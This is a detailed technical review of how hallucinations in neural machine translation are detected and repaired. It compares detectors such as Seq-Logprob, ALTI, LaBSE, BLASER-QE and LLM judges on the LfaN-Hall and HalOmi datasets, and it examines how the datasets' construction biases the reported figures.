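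ALTI estimates how much the source contributed to each output token, compared with the tokens already generated. It treats each layer's output as a sum of vectors, one from each input token, and measures how much each vector contributes to the sum. For each output token, Dale and colleagues add up the contributions of all source tokens, then average these totals over the translation. A low average suggests a hallucination. Like Seq-Logprob, ALTI is an internal detector, but it measures detachment from the source directly instead of inferring it from low confidence.

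Wass-Combo, from the optimal transport paper, looks for unusual attention patterns. Averaging the attention weights over all output tokens gives the share of attention $\pi_j$ that each source token $j$ received. The detector uses two distances. One compares these shares with an even spread over the $n$ source tokens:

$$s_{\text{unif}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

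If five source tokens receive shares of 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15, the distance is 0.05. If the final full stop receives 0.8 and the other four tokens 0.05 each, the distance is 0.6, which suggests that the model made little use of the words.

The other distance compares the pattern with stored patterns from good translations of similar length. It is a Wasserstein distance, which can be pictured as the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Work here is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. The score is the average distance to the four closest patterns among up to 1,000 stored ones. Wass-Combo uses the first distance when it is above the 99.9th percentile for the stored translations, and the second otherwise.

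LaBSE is an external model that produces sentence embeddings. It was trained to pick out the true translation of a sentence from several alternatives, which is similar to spotting a detached translation. The detector uses the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the source and the translation.

Dale and colleagues also tested XNLI, an entailment model that works across languages. They multiplied the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source.

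| Detector | Type | AUROC | FPR@90TPR | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | Internal | 83.4 | 59.0% | 13.9% |
| Neglected source words | Internal | 79.4 | 72.8% | – |
| ALTI | Internal | 84.3 | 66.3% | 12.5% |
| Wass-Combo | Internal | 87.2 | 47.6% | – |
| COMET-QE | External | 70.2 | 57.2% | 14.2% |
| CometKiwi | External | 87.0 | 53.6% | – |
| XNLI | External | 90.9 | – | 24.1% |
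| LaBSE | External | 91.7 | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| COMET | Needs a reference | 83.4 | – | 19.2% |

The precision figures and all figures in the XNLI and COMET rows come from Dale and colleagues, who count 323 hallucinations. The other figures come from the optimal transport paper, where the count is 294.

LaBSE is clearly the best single detector here, raising fewer than half as many false alarms as Seq-Logprob at the 90% threshold. Wass-Combo is the best internal detector. LASER is also a multilingual embedding model, but its AUROC is only 79.4. Dale and colleagues point out that LASER, unlike LaBSE, was not trained to rank translations, so a model's training seems to matter more than whether it compares sentences across languages.

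The 53.6% false positive rate for CometKiwi is doubtful. Himmi and colleagues report the same AUROC but a rate of 35.2%, which fits the other results better. In the optimal transport paper, the false positive rates for catching 90% of each type of hallucination separately are 34%, 43% and 24%. The loosest of those three thresholds would catch at least 90% of every type, and therefore of all hallucinations, so the overall rate should be no higher than about 43%.

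### Results by type of hallucination

The overall figures combine three quite different problems. This table gives AUROC for each type, with FPR@90TPR in brackets, from the optimal transport paper:

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 95.6 (4.6%) | 80.2 (65.4%) | 71.1 (73.0%) |
| ALTI | 98.2 (2.2%) | 73.8 (89.4%) | 71.4 (76.7%) |
| Wass-Combo | 96.6 (3.6%) | 78.9 (64.6%) | 85.7 (41.4%) |
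| CometKiwi | 87.8 (33.7%) | 81.8 (43.0%) | 93.0 (23.8%) |
| LaBSE | 98.9 (0.5%) | 89.7 (28.9%) | 84.6 (50.3%) |

Every detector except CometKiwi easily detects fully detached hallucinations. Seq-Logprob catches 90% of them while flagging fewer than one in twenty other translations, even in a set with many difficult cases. ALTI did better in tests by Dale and colleagues, with a precision of 67.4% at the threshold that catches 90% of fully detached hallucinations, compared with 31.0% for Seq-Logprob. Averaging over output tokens works well for this type because almost every token is detached from the source. However, the results come from a sample with little variety, since the model produced only 44 distinct translations for the 118 sentences.

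Strongly detached hallucinations are much harder to detect. The distributions of their Seq-Logprob and ALTI scores each have two peaks, one near the scores of full hallucinations and one near those of ordinary errors. Dale and colleagues suggest that the proportion of hallucinated words might explain the two peaks, but they did not test this. The labels may also contribute to the difficulty, since the two translators often disagreed about this type.

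Seq-Logprob is weakest at detecting oscillatory hallucinations. The repetition itself may be the cause, because once a model has written a phrase twice, a third copy can become very probable, and each copy raises the average log-probability. Many of the examples are also mild. One translation reads "This, as economists say, puts the par value before the par value", which is wrong in only one place. At one threshold, more than 90% of the oscillatory hallucinations that Wass-Combo missed were too mild for the repeated-phrase rule to flag.

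The optimal transport paper has more striking evidence from two other languages. It uses an extended release of the quality ratings from Fomicheva and colleagues, with 7,000 translations per language pair. It counts a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three raters gave it 1 out of 100. By this definition, there were 237 hallucinations for Romanian–English, nearly all fully detached, and 30 for Nepali–English, nearly all oscillatory. Seq-Logprob had an AUROC of 92.0 for Romanian and 26.4 for Nepali.

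An AUROC of 26.4 is far worse than chance, meaning the Nepali model was usually more confident in these hallucinations than in its other translations. There are only thirty cases, and their labels are inferred from ratings, but the gap is too large to be an accident of sampling. Yet Seq-Logprob followed human quality ratings fairly well for Nepali, with a correlation of 0.48 in the study by Fomicheva and colleagues. A score can therefore track quality across a whole test set and still usually rank hallucinations above other translations.

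The mix of types also explains why Wass-Combo scores higher overall than Seq-Logprob. The overall AUROC is roughly the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by the number of hallucinations of that type. For the fully and strongly detached types alone, this average is about 89 for both detectors, so Wass-Combo's lead comes almost entirely from the 86 oscillatory cases. We should not expect it to beat Seq-Logprob on a test set with few oscillations, and it later did much worse than Seq-Logprob in other languages.

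### How the choice of candidates affects the figures

At least one method flagged each translation in LfaN-Hall as suspicious, so even the 2,048 correct ones are much harder to tell from hallucinations than typical correct translations are. Dale and colleagues note that these correct translations often have very low COMET scores.

This sampling greatly inflates false positive rates. At the threshold where Seq-Logprob flags 0.4% of all 1.3 million translations, its false positive rate in ordinary use on similar text can't be much above 0.4%. But the researchers deliberately took about 500 of these flagged translations for the dataset, and at most 294 of them can be hallucinations. The same threshold must therefore flag about 200 or more of the dataset's 3,121 non-hallucinations, a false positive rate of at least 6%.

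The 59% rate for Seq-Logprob at 90% recall is inflated in the same way. None of these papers measures the rate on everyday text, because that would require labels for a random sample of translations, nearly all of which would be correct.

Precision could be even lower in ordinary use, where hallucinations are rarer. If 0.2% of translations were hallucinations, a detector that caught 90% of them with a false positive rate of only 5% would have a precision of 3.5%, compared with 13.9% for Seq-Logprob on LfaN-Hall.

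The selection also complicates comparisons between detectors. Seq-Logprob helped to choose the candidates, so the dataset contains many of its worst false alarms, correct translations to which the model gave unusually low probabilities. LaBSE, XNLI and CometKiwi were not used, so correct translations that only they would flag as hallucinations are mostly missing. This probably exaggerates LaBSE's lead over Seq-Logprob and CometKiwi's improvement over COMET-QE. Wass-Combo was not used either, but two attention measures were, so the dataset does include correct translations with odd attention patterns.

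The dataset is also biased in favor of the ten original methods, because it contains the hallucinations they found and may lack others that different detectors would have found. The translators never saw a hallucination if the model was confident in it, repeated it under dropout and produced it with normal attention, and the quality measures missed it too. Recall on LfaN-Hall is therefore the share of known hallucinations that a detector catches, and its recall on all hallucinations in the 1.3 million translations could be lower.

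## Human labels of hallucinations across eighteen translation directions

LfaN-Hall covers one small model translating from German to English, two languages with plenty of training data. To build HalOmi, Dale and colleagues had professional translators label 2,865 translations in eighteen directions, all from one multilingual model. Several conclusions drawn from LfaN-Hall did not hold on HalOmi.

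### Building HalOmi

The translations come from the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual model, with 600 million parameters. Dale and colleagues chose this version because it was the most popular and probably hallucinated the most. Ten directions pair English with a high-resource language (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish), and six pair it with a low-resource language (Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba). The last two, Spanish–Yoruba and Yoruba–Spanish, are "zero-shot" because the training data paired each language with English but never with the other.

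The source sentences come partly from FLORES-200, a clean multilingual test set. Because the model rarely hallucinates on such text in high-resource languages, the researchers added noisier text, comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They also stopped the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens. This would have blocked many of the oscillatory hallucinations in LfaN-Hall, such as the one that repeats "is the name of".

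About a quarter of the translations in HalOmi are a random sample. The researchers chose the rest for their suspicious scores on detectors, which were Seq-Logprob, ALTI, LaBSE, LASER, XNLI, COMET-QE and two measures that need a reference translation. The random quarter makes HalOmi somewhat closer to everyday output than LfaN-Hall, which contains only translations that at least one method had flagged.

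Two translators worked on each language after scoring at least 96% on a qualification test. One labelled the translations and the other reviewed the labels. The review probably caught mistakes, but unlike LfaN-Hall, the dataset has no independent second set of labels for measuring disagreement.

One full hallucination in the data is "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying", a translation of a German fragment about checked documents. A partial one is in the Chinese translation of an English sentence about a hockey player with two goals and two assists. In the translation, he won two awards but did not receive any awards, and the annotators marked only the second half as hallucinated.

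Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues counted the labels for *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*. Their counts add up as follows:

| Directions | No hallucination | Word-level | Partial | Full | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (10) | 1,343 | 55 | 30 | 109 | 13% |
| Low-resource (6) | 611 | 128 | 195 | 91 | 40% |
| Spanish–Yoruba, both ways (2) | 177 | 42 | 66 | 18 | 42% |

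These shares overstate how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use, because most of the translations were suspicious to begin with. More than half of the hallucinations in high-resource directions are full, compared with about a fifth in low-resource directions.

Dale and colleagues observe that the model hallucinated more when translating into English in high-resource pairs, and more when translating out of English in low-resource pairs. In the label counts, the low-resource pattern holds only for full hallucinations. When all severities are counted, hallucinations were at least slightly more common into English in all three low-resource pairs. The source texts also differed by direction, since the Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba sentences all came from FLORES-200, while some of the English ones were comments.

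### Scoring four levels of severity

The HalOmi ranking score, which extends AUROC to several severities, is the share of pairs with different labels that a detector puts in the right order:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{pairs with different labels}}$$

The task that $R$ measures depends on the mix of labels. English–Russian has 141 translations without hallucinations, one with a word-level hallucination, two with partial hallucinations and two with full ones. They form 713 pairs with different labels, and 705 of these compare a hallucination with a non-hallucination, so $R$ is almost the same as ordinary AUROC. Manipuri–English has 43, 45, 58 and 6 translations in the same four categories, which form 7,915 such pairs. In 41% of them, both translations are hallucinations and the detector has to tell which is worse.

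English–Russian has only five hallucinations, so a detector that ranks just one of them badly can lose almost 20 points. Averages over several directions are therefore more reliable than the score for any one direction.

### Results by resource level

Dale and colleagues presented the scores for each direction in a chart. Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), in *OTTAWA*, list many of them as numbers, with these averages:

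| Detector | Type | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish–Yoruba | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | Internal | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| ALTI | Internal | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Wass-Combo | Needs stored translations | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| LaBSE | External | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| BLASER-QE | External | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

In high-resource directions, Seq-Logprob does about as well as the two best external detectors. On LfaN-Hall, LaBSE's AUROC was eight points higher than Seq-Logprob's. ALTI and Wass-Combo also did slightly better than Seq-Logprob there, but neither does better here.

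Most external detectors do much worse on low-resource languages, probably because their training data contained little text in those languages. XNLI, the second-best detector on LfaN-Hall, falls close to chance. LaBSE scores range from 0.56 to 0.80 across the six low-resource directions, so it remains useful in some of them.

Dale and colleagues conclude that Seq-Logprob was the most robust of the earlier detectors. It has the highest average of them, but leads LaBSE by only about 0.01. It is also less stable than ALTI across resource levels, losing 18 points between high-resource and low-resource directions while ALTI loses 7. Seq-Logprob and ALTI, the two internal detectors, are about equally good for low-resource languages, and ALTI is ahead for Spanish–Yoruba.

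Some of this decline may reflect differences in hallucination severity rather than language. Full hallucinations were far easier to detect than strongly detached ones on LfaN-Hall, and in HalOmi they make up a much smaller share of hallucinations in low-resource directions than in high-resource ones. A detector that worked equally well in every language would therefore probably still score lower on the low-resource directions. Comparing hallucinations of the same severity across languages would separate the effects of severity and language, but many directions have too few examples of each severity.

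Seq-Logprob is also specific to hallucinations. When Dale and colleagues removed the hallucinations and looked for omissions in the remaining translations, Seq-Logprob scored 0.56 on average. A variant of ALTI that measures how much the model used each source token, rather than how much each output token depended on the source, scored 0.77.

### Why BLASER-QE is an exception

BLASER 2.0-QE (BLASER-QE) is the only external detector tested that clearly beats the internal ones on low-resource languages. It builds on SONAR, a model that represents sentences from many languages as vectors. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers trained it on about 123,000 translations with human quality ratings, covering 62 language pairs and 24 translation systems.

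Most of BLASER-QE's advantage seems to come from SONAR rather than from the ratings. Benkirane and colleagues tested the plain cosine similarity between SONAR vectors on sixteen of the eighteen directions, leaving out the two with German. It scored 0.80 on average, against 0.81 for BLASER-QE. Other embeddings, from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, were as good as SONAR in high-resource directions but at least eight points worse in the others.

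BLASER-QE may have a small unfair advantage in HalOmi because it was not used to choose the candidates, just as LaBSE was not used to choose those in LfaN-Hall. But its nine-point lead over Seq-Logprob in low-resource directions is probably too large to come from selection alone.

A score of 0.79 still means that about one pair in five is in the wrong order. This matters for studies that use BLASER-QE in place of human labels, as *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* does to collect hallucinations for training.

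### The failure of attention distance

Wass-Combo, which detects unusual attention patterns, was the best internal detector on LfaN-Hall but was close to chance on HalOmi. A faulty implementation is probably not the reason, because Dale and colleagues tested their own implementation on LfaN-Hall and came within two points of the original result. They also collected about 600,000 reference translations for each HalOmi direction, so the method had enough good translations for comparison.

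They found that NLLB puts about 75% of its attention on the marker that ends the source sentence. It does this in good and bad translations alike, so the distance between its attention pattern and an even spread is almost useless for detecting hallucinations. Ignoring the marker raised the score for that distance from 0.49 to 0.55, and no other variant did better.

The ban on repeated sequences may be a second reason. On LfaN-Hall, Wass-Combo outperformed Seq-Logprob almost entirely because of oscillatory hallucinations, which the ban makes rare. It did detect omissions on HalOmi, with a score of about 0.7, so the attention patterns contain some information about the source.

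### Errors on individual translations

The HalOmi paper also gives ALTI and LaBSE scores for the English–Spanish examples discussed earlier. For all three detectors, a lower number means a higher risk:

| Source | Output | Human label | Seq-Logprob | ALTI | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | Correct | −2.76 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | Correct | −1.99 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
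| "Speaker of the House" (in a longer sentence) | Adds "de Representantes" | Hallucination | −0.39 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | Hallucination | −2.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| ":Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" | Full hallucination | −2.18 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | Full hallucination | −2.40 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The correct translation "Kemet." has the worst Seq-Logprob but the best ALTI and LaBSE scores, because the output copies the source and depends heavily on it. ALTI and LaBSE also rank the two full hallucinations last, while Seq-Logprob ranks them among correct and nearly correct translations of other short inputs.

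None of the three detectors flags "de Representantes", and a useful detector probably shouldn't. Dale and colleagues note that their severity levels are based on the number of hallucinated words, not on how much the meaning changes. A harmless addition of three words therefore ranks as worse than a single invented word that reverses the meaning.

These examples are hand-picked, and on average Seq-Logprob beats ALTI in high-resource directions. But the examples suggest that the detectors make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them.

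### Finding the hallucinated words

Because the annotators marked individual words, HalOmi can also test whether a detector finds the right part of a translation. Dale and colleagues scored each word by its log-probability or by how much the source contributed to it according to ALTI. If the model had split a word into several tokens, the riskiest token determined the score. The figures are ordinary AUROC, as listed by Huang and colleagues:

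| Word-level detector | High-resource | Low-resource | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Source contribution (ALTI) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

This is the opposite of the result for whole sentences, where Seq-Logprob did better. The difference may be because averaging over a sentence dilutes the false alarms that log-probability produces at the start. Source contribution can also detect a hallucinated word that is probable only because it fits the words before it.

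Source contribution is also biased: it tends to flag the ends of words, because a model that has generated most of a long word can complete it without using the source. Dale and colleagues combined log-probability and source contribution in a simple classifier trained on the labels, which noticeably improved detection. For high-resource languages, ALTI can help a human editor find which words to check, and adding log-probability makes it more useful, but neither measure is very accurate for low-resource languages.

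### Combining detectors

STARE, the method from Himmi and colleagues, combines detectors without training on labels. Different detectors use different scales, so it first finds the lowest and highest score from each detector $k$ on a reference set of unlabelled translations. It then uses the position of a new score $s_k$ within that range as a weight:

$$\text{STARE} = \sum_{k} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{s_k - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

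A detector that gives a translation an unusually high risk therefore has more influence on the total. Himmi and colleagues tested STARE on both labelled datasets. For HalOmi they used only the ten high-resource directions and merged the three severity levels into one, so the figures cannot be compared with the ranking scores above.

| Detector | LfaN-Hall: AUROC | LfaN-Hall: FPR@90TPR | HalOmi: AUROC | HalOmi: FPR@90TPR |
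|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 83.4 | 59.0% | 86.7 | 28.9% |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 26.9% | 88.8 | 35.0% |
| STARE, internal detectors | 89.1 | 42.5% | 89.9 | 30.4% |
| STARE, external detectors | 93.3 | 20.7% | 89.8 | 32.7% |
| STARE, all detectors | 94.1 | 17.1% | 91.2 | 28.9% |

(The internal group includes Wass-Combo.) On LfaN-Hall, the combination produces about a third fewer false alarms than LaBSE at the 90% threshold. On HalOmi, STARE has the highest AUROC, but its false positive rate is no better than that of Seq-Logprob alone, so running the other six detectors doesn't reduce false alarms when the goal is to catch 90% of hallucinations in these languages.

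A smaller combination could be enough. LaBSE and Seq-Logprob together reached an AUROC of 90.4 on HalOmi, with a false positive rate of 27.5%. Himmi and colleagues chose this as the best pair using the test labels, so it might do slightly worse on new data. On LfaN-Hall, the best set of four was ALTI, Wass-Combo, CometKiwi and LaBSE, without Seq-Logprob. The best combination therefore depends on the model and the kinds of hallucination it produces.

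It is also unclear which translations the HalOmi figures cover. Himmi and colleagues describe more than 3,000 translations, nearly 35% of them hallucinations, but the ten directions contain only 1,537 natural translations, 13% of them hallucinations. The extra translations may come from the deliberately perturbed model whose output Dale and colleagues also had labelled. If so, the results partly reflect artificial hallucinations.

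### Aligning words

Huang and colleagues look for translated words that have no counterpart in the source. Their external method, OTTAWA, needs only the source and its translation, and works in four steps.

1. LaBSE turns every word of the source and the translation into a vector.
2. The method adds an artificial "null" word at the same distance from every real word. This distance is normally the median distance between source words and translated words.
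3. It finds the cheapest way to match each translated word to source words or to the null word. A source word has limited capacity, but the null word can accept any number of matches.
4. The hallucination score combines the share of unmatched words with the total weight assigned to the null word.

The null word matters because ordinary alignment tools are designed to match every word, on the assumption that the translation is correct. With the same LaBSE vectors, the best existing tool that Huang and colleagues tried averaged 0.72 on HalOmi, compared with 0.79 for OTTAWA. These results cover all eighteen directions and use the original ranking score, so they are directly comparable with those from Dale and colleagues.

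OTTAWA scored 0.91 in high-resource directions, slightly above BLASER-QE and LaBSE, but only 0.67 in low-resource ones. Its overall average equals that of Seq-Logprob, which needs much less computation. OTTAWA's main advantage is that it can separate hallucinations from omissions by running the alignment in both directions. A single similarity score, such as LaBSE's, is low for both.

In the table by Huang and colleagues, the BLASER-QE scores for Manipuri and Yoruba match those from Benkirane and colleagues only if the two languages are swapped, so the rows for the existing detectors are probably mislabelled. Comparisons for individual low-resource directions therefore need some care, but the group averages include both languages and are unaffected.

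### Language models as judges

Benkirane and colleagues prompted eight general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Llama 3 70B, to judge whether a translation contained information unrelated to its source. Each prompt included the source and the translation and asked for a label only. Some prompts also included the three questions from the HalOmi guidelines, but a limit of 15 output tokens left no room for written reasoning.

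The main test merges all severities into one label and uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With $TP$ and $FP$ for correct and false alarms, and $TN$ and $FN$ for translations correctly and wrongly passed, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for random ones. If 10 of 100 translations are hallucinations, a detector that catches 7 of them and wrongly flags 5 others has an MCC of about 0.59.

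Across the eight high-resource directions in the test, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.63 and BLASER-QE 0.46. In the other eight directions, Claude Sonnet had the highest average, but BLASER-QE was roughly level with it. For Spanish–Yoruba in both directions, Claude Opus averaged 0.28 and BLASER-QE 0.11.

BLASER-QE was at a disadvantage in this test because it needs a threshold. The researchers chose it using the two German directions, where 10% of translations are hallucinations, and applied it to every direction, including Manipuri–English, where 72% are. BLASER-QE missed many hallucinations in low-resource languages, which could happen even with a good ranking if the threshold did not suit the language.

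The researchers also asked for one of the four severity labels and calculated the HalOmi ranking score, which needs no threshold. BLASER-QE was then the best detector overall. They did not test Seq-Logprob, but averaging its scores from Huang and colleagues over the same sixteen directions allows a comparison:

| Detector | Eight high-resource directions | Eight other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.89 | 0.68 |
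| BLASER-QE | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The judges look much worse than Seq-Logprob here, but the score probably treats them unfairly. A model with four possible answers gives many translations the same label, and the calculation seems to count such ties as errors. One model scored 0.04 on English–Manipuri, which would otherwise mean that it put nearly every pair in the wrong order. (The rows for Claude Opus and Llama 3 70B are identical in every direction, so at least one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

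The judges are better at yes-or-no decisions in high-resource languages, while continuous scores are better at ranking. Neither comparison shows which would be better with a well-chosen threshold for each language. The judges date from 2024, and current language models might do considerably better, especially if they can reason before answering. But HalOmi has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its labels during training.

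### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the HalOmi translations to study automatic quality measures. It compared average log-probabilities from GemmaX2-28-9B, a nine-billion-parameter translation model, with a "coverage score", Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of how much of the source meaning a translation preserves. The log-probability rose steadily with coverage. Two large quality estimation models were erratic in the middle range of coverage, where partial hallucinations and omissions are common, and often gave flawed translations high scores.

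Wang and colleagues describe the low probabilities as "lying with hesitation", but NLLB wrote the translations and GemmaX2 only scored them. The result therefore concerns the use of one model's log-probabilities to detect hallucinations in another model's translations. Coverage also measures omission more directly than hallucination, because a translation can preserve the whole source and still add invented content.

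*Fact over Fiction* (2026) also uses new data, covering Sinhala–English, which HalOmi leaves out. It studies a combination of a trained detector, Seq-Logprob and LaBSE on output from eight translation systems, and argues that low-resource languages need more than standard uncertainty scores. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a far larger dataset of 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs. Professional translators marked the hallucinated passages, and the researchers tested automatic quality measures and language models on them. HAT has 8,000 to 10,000 translations per language pair, compared with at most 197 per direction in HalOmi, so it could support much more precise comparisons between languages.

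### The missing test of agreement

Dale and colleagues tested no detector based on agreement among samples. They took Seq-Logprob as the best detector from the German–English study and left out MC-DSim, which had performed worse. None of the later HalOmi studies described here tested an agreement-based detector either, and there seems to be no published test of one on this data.

The closest later evidence comes from Sarti and colleagues, who tested dropout variance on a larger NLLB model. They mention HalOmi as a suitable dataset but did not use it, and their score compares probabilities rather than alternative translations.

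The missing test would be most informative for low-resource languages, where the two studies of human quality ratings gave conflicting results on whether agreement beats Seq-Logprob. Seq-Logprob also has more room for improvement there than in high-resource directions. The test would be fairly easy to run, since the NLLB model is public and anyone could generate ten alternatives for each of the 2,865 source sentences. Comparing the meaning of the alternatives would be harder, because some are in Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, but word overlap or SONAR vectors could provide a first result.

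## Experiments that regenerate or perturb translations

Agreement-based detectors assume that a model that has hallucinated will probably produce a different translation if it tries the sentence again. Two studies tested this by having the German–English model behind LfaN-Hall retranslate suspicious sentences and asking people to label the results. Other researchers start from a working translation and perturb the source or the model until a hallucination appears. This yields many examples, but a detector that does well on them may do worse on hallucinations that occur naturally.

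### DeHallucinator

Guerreiro and colleagues designed DeHallucinator to replace suspicious translations as well as flag them. It works in three steps.

1. Flag a translation if its Seq-Logprob is below a threshold.
2. Generate ten alternatives with MC dropout.
3. Score the alternatives with COMET-QE and deliver the best one.

They tried it on 200 translations, drawn at random from those Seq-Logprob had flagged in LfaN-Hall, and collected new human labels. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell threefold. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. The sentence about mobile phones, which had come out as a remark about friendly staff, now had a clumsy but real translation, describing phones "able to do everything except on laundry and dustproofing".

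The researchers conclude that most hallucinations result from "bad luck" during generation, since a small change to the model's parameters is usually enough to produce a good translation. This supports the assumption behind agreement scores, but less strongly than it seems from the figures, because DeHallucinator needs only one good alternative in ten. If each dropout pass had a 20% chance of producing a correct translation, the chance of at least one in ten would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. About eight of the ten would still be wrong, and if they all repeated the hallucination, MC-DSim would be high and miss it. The annotators labelled only the alternative that COMET-QE chose, so the 85% doesn't measure how many of the ten were good.

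The experiment also covers only translations with a low Seq-Logprob. It therefore excludes hallucinations to which the model assigned a high probability, and those may well be the most likely to reappear unchanged when the model translates the source again.

### Generating and choosing alternatives

Dale and colleagues compared several ways to carry out the second and third steps. To generate alternatives, they tried ordinary beam search, two versions of beam search that force the candidates to differ, random sampling, and MC dropout with and without beam search. MC dropout with beam search clearly gave the best final translations. Quality measured by COMET was still rising at ten alternatives, so more would probably help. The comparison did not test whether dropout is also the best source of variation for a detector, which needs alternatives that stay similar when the delivered translation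 is good and differ when it is a hallucination.

To evaluate the choice among alternatives, three annotators labeled the results for 200 sentences, most of which had originally produced hallucinations. A majority vote decided each label, and ties counted as hallucinations. The middle column below shows the remainder.

| Translation | Correct | Other error | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 27% | 53% |
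| Alternative chosen by ALTI | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Alternative chosen by COMET-QE | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Alternative chosen by LaBSE | 56% | 28% | 16% |

LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations than ALTI or COMET-QE. ALTI matched COMET-QE on hallucinations and needs only the translation model, so this kind of repair is possible in languages that have no quality estimation model.

The method in the COMET-QE row is essentially the same as DeHallucinator, but 54% of the final translations were correct instead of 85%. Hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.4, close to the earlier threefold drop. The results differed more on ordinary errors. DeHallucinator corrected most of them, but here their share hardly changed. This sample also started with fewer correct translations, and the two sets of annotators may have applied different standards.

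### Why fully detached hallucinations are hardest to repair

Guerreiro and colleagues found that fully detached hallucinations were the hardest for DeHallucinator to fix. Either none of the ten alternatives was a good translation, or COMET-QE failed to pick a good one. The second explanation is plausible because COMET-QE missed almost all fully detached hallucinations when used as a detector.

Some automatic scores from Dale and colleagues help to separate the two. They rated the final translations with XNLI, the cross-lingual entailment model, on a scale where most translations score close to 0 or close to 100. These are the averages by type of original translation:

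| Original translation | Before | Chosen by COMET-QE | Chosen by LaBSE | Chosen by XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 2 | 59 | 74 | 75 |
| Strongly detached | 30 | 69 | 80 | 83 |
| Other errors | 80 | 85 | 92 | 98 |
| Correct | 93 | 93 | 94 | 97 |

The last column uses XNLI both to choose and to rate, so it is the highest average that these alternatives allow. An average of 75 suggests that about three quarters of the fully detached hallucinations had at least one acceptable alternative. COMET-QE reached only 59, so it must often have passed over a good one. But for about a quarter of the fully detached cases, and a sixth of the strongly detached ones, none of the ten was good by this measure. These fractions are rough, since XNLI makes mistakes too. (The paper describes 150 sentences of each type, although LfaN-Hall has only 118 fully detached hallucinations, so some sentences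 may have appeared more than once.)

### Memorised text and repeated hallucinations

All ten passes might fail because the model has memorised the wrong sentence. Raunak and colleagues showed that such memorisation can happen when the training data pairs each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones. Their model hallucinated on nine of 21 unseen German sentences, and eight of those nine outputs were exact copies of a training reference. When they instead added the same number of mismatched pairs without repeating any sentence, the model hallucinated on seven, and none of those outputs was a copy.

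Natural hallucinations are rarely exact copies of text in the training data. Guerreiro and colleagues found only four such copies among the 44 distinct fully detached translations in LfaN-Hall. The rest seem to be new combinations of phrases that are common in the training data, so a filter looking for exact copies would miss about nine in ten of these translations.

The 44 outputs account for all 118 fully detached hallucinations, so the model produced each one for almost three different sources on average. Retranslating one of those sources doesn't always produce the same sentence, however. The sentence about friendly and helpful staff is one of the recurring outputs, but it disappeared from the translation of the source about mobile phones when dropout was applied.

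The rate of failed repairs also does not measure how often an agreement score would miss a hallucination. If all ten alternatives are different hallucinations, the repair fails, but the low agreement exposes the error. MC-DSim provides more direct evidence. It detected a good proportion of the hallucinations in LfaN-Hall, so many of this model's hallucinations did change from run to run.

When a hallucination persists, a second model helps more if it differs enough from the first. Guerreiro and colleagues studied large multilingual models and replaced their hallucinations with translations from other models. Models from the same family, M2M, corrected oscillatory hallucinations more often than detached ones. The researchers call the detached hallucinations "sticky" and attribute them to shared training data. The largest M2M model had particular trouble correcting the detached hallucinations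 of a small model trained on its outputs. NLLB and ChatGPT, from outside the M2M family, improved the translations much more.

In the same study, more than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same toxic sentences appeared for several sources and in several models. The researchers found exact matches among the reference translations in the web text used to build the training data. The hallucinations were identified by automatic detectors, without human labels, but the exact matches are strong evidence of memorisation. Comparing two M2M models would be a poor way to catch these hallucinations, because both models can produce the same sentence.

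### Inducing hallucinations by changing the source

Other experiments change the source slightly, rather than the model or its output, and check whether the translation collapses. Raunak and colleagues tested whether memorisation makes this more likely. They trained ten models on different subsets of the data and measured how much better the models reproduced each reference when that sentence pair was in their training set. They then inserted common tokens, one at a time, at the start of the 100 most memorised sources. When they measured memorisation with chrF, at least one insertion produced a hallucination for 51 of these sources, compared with one of 100 random sources. The gap depends on the measure. The counts were 42 and 2 with BLEU, and 8 and 4 when a translation had to match its reference exactly.

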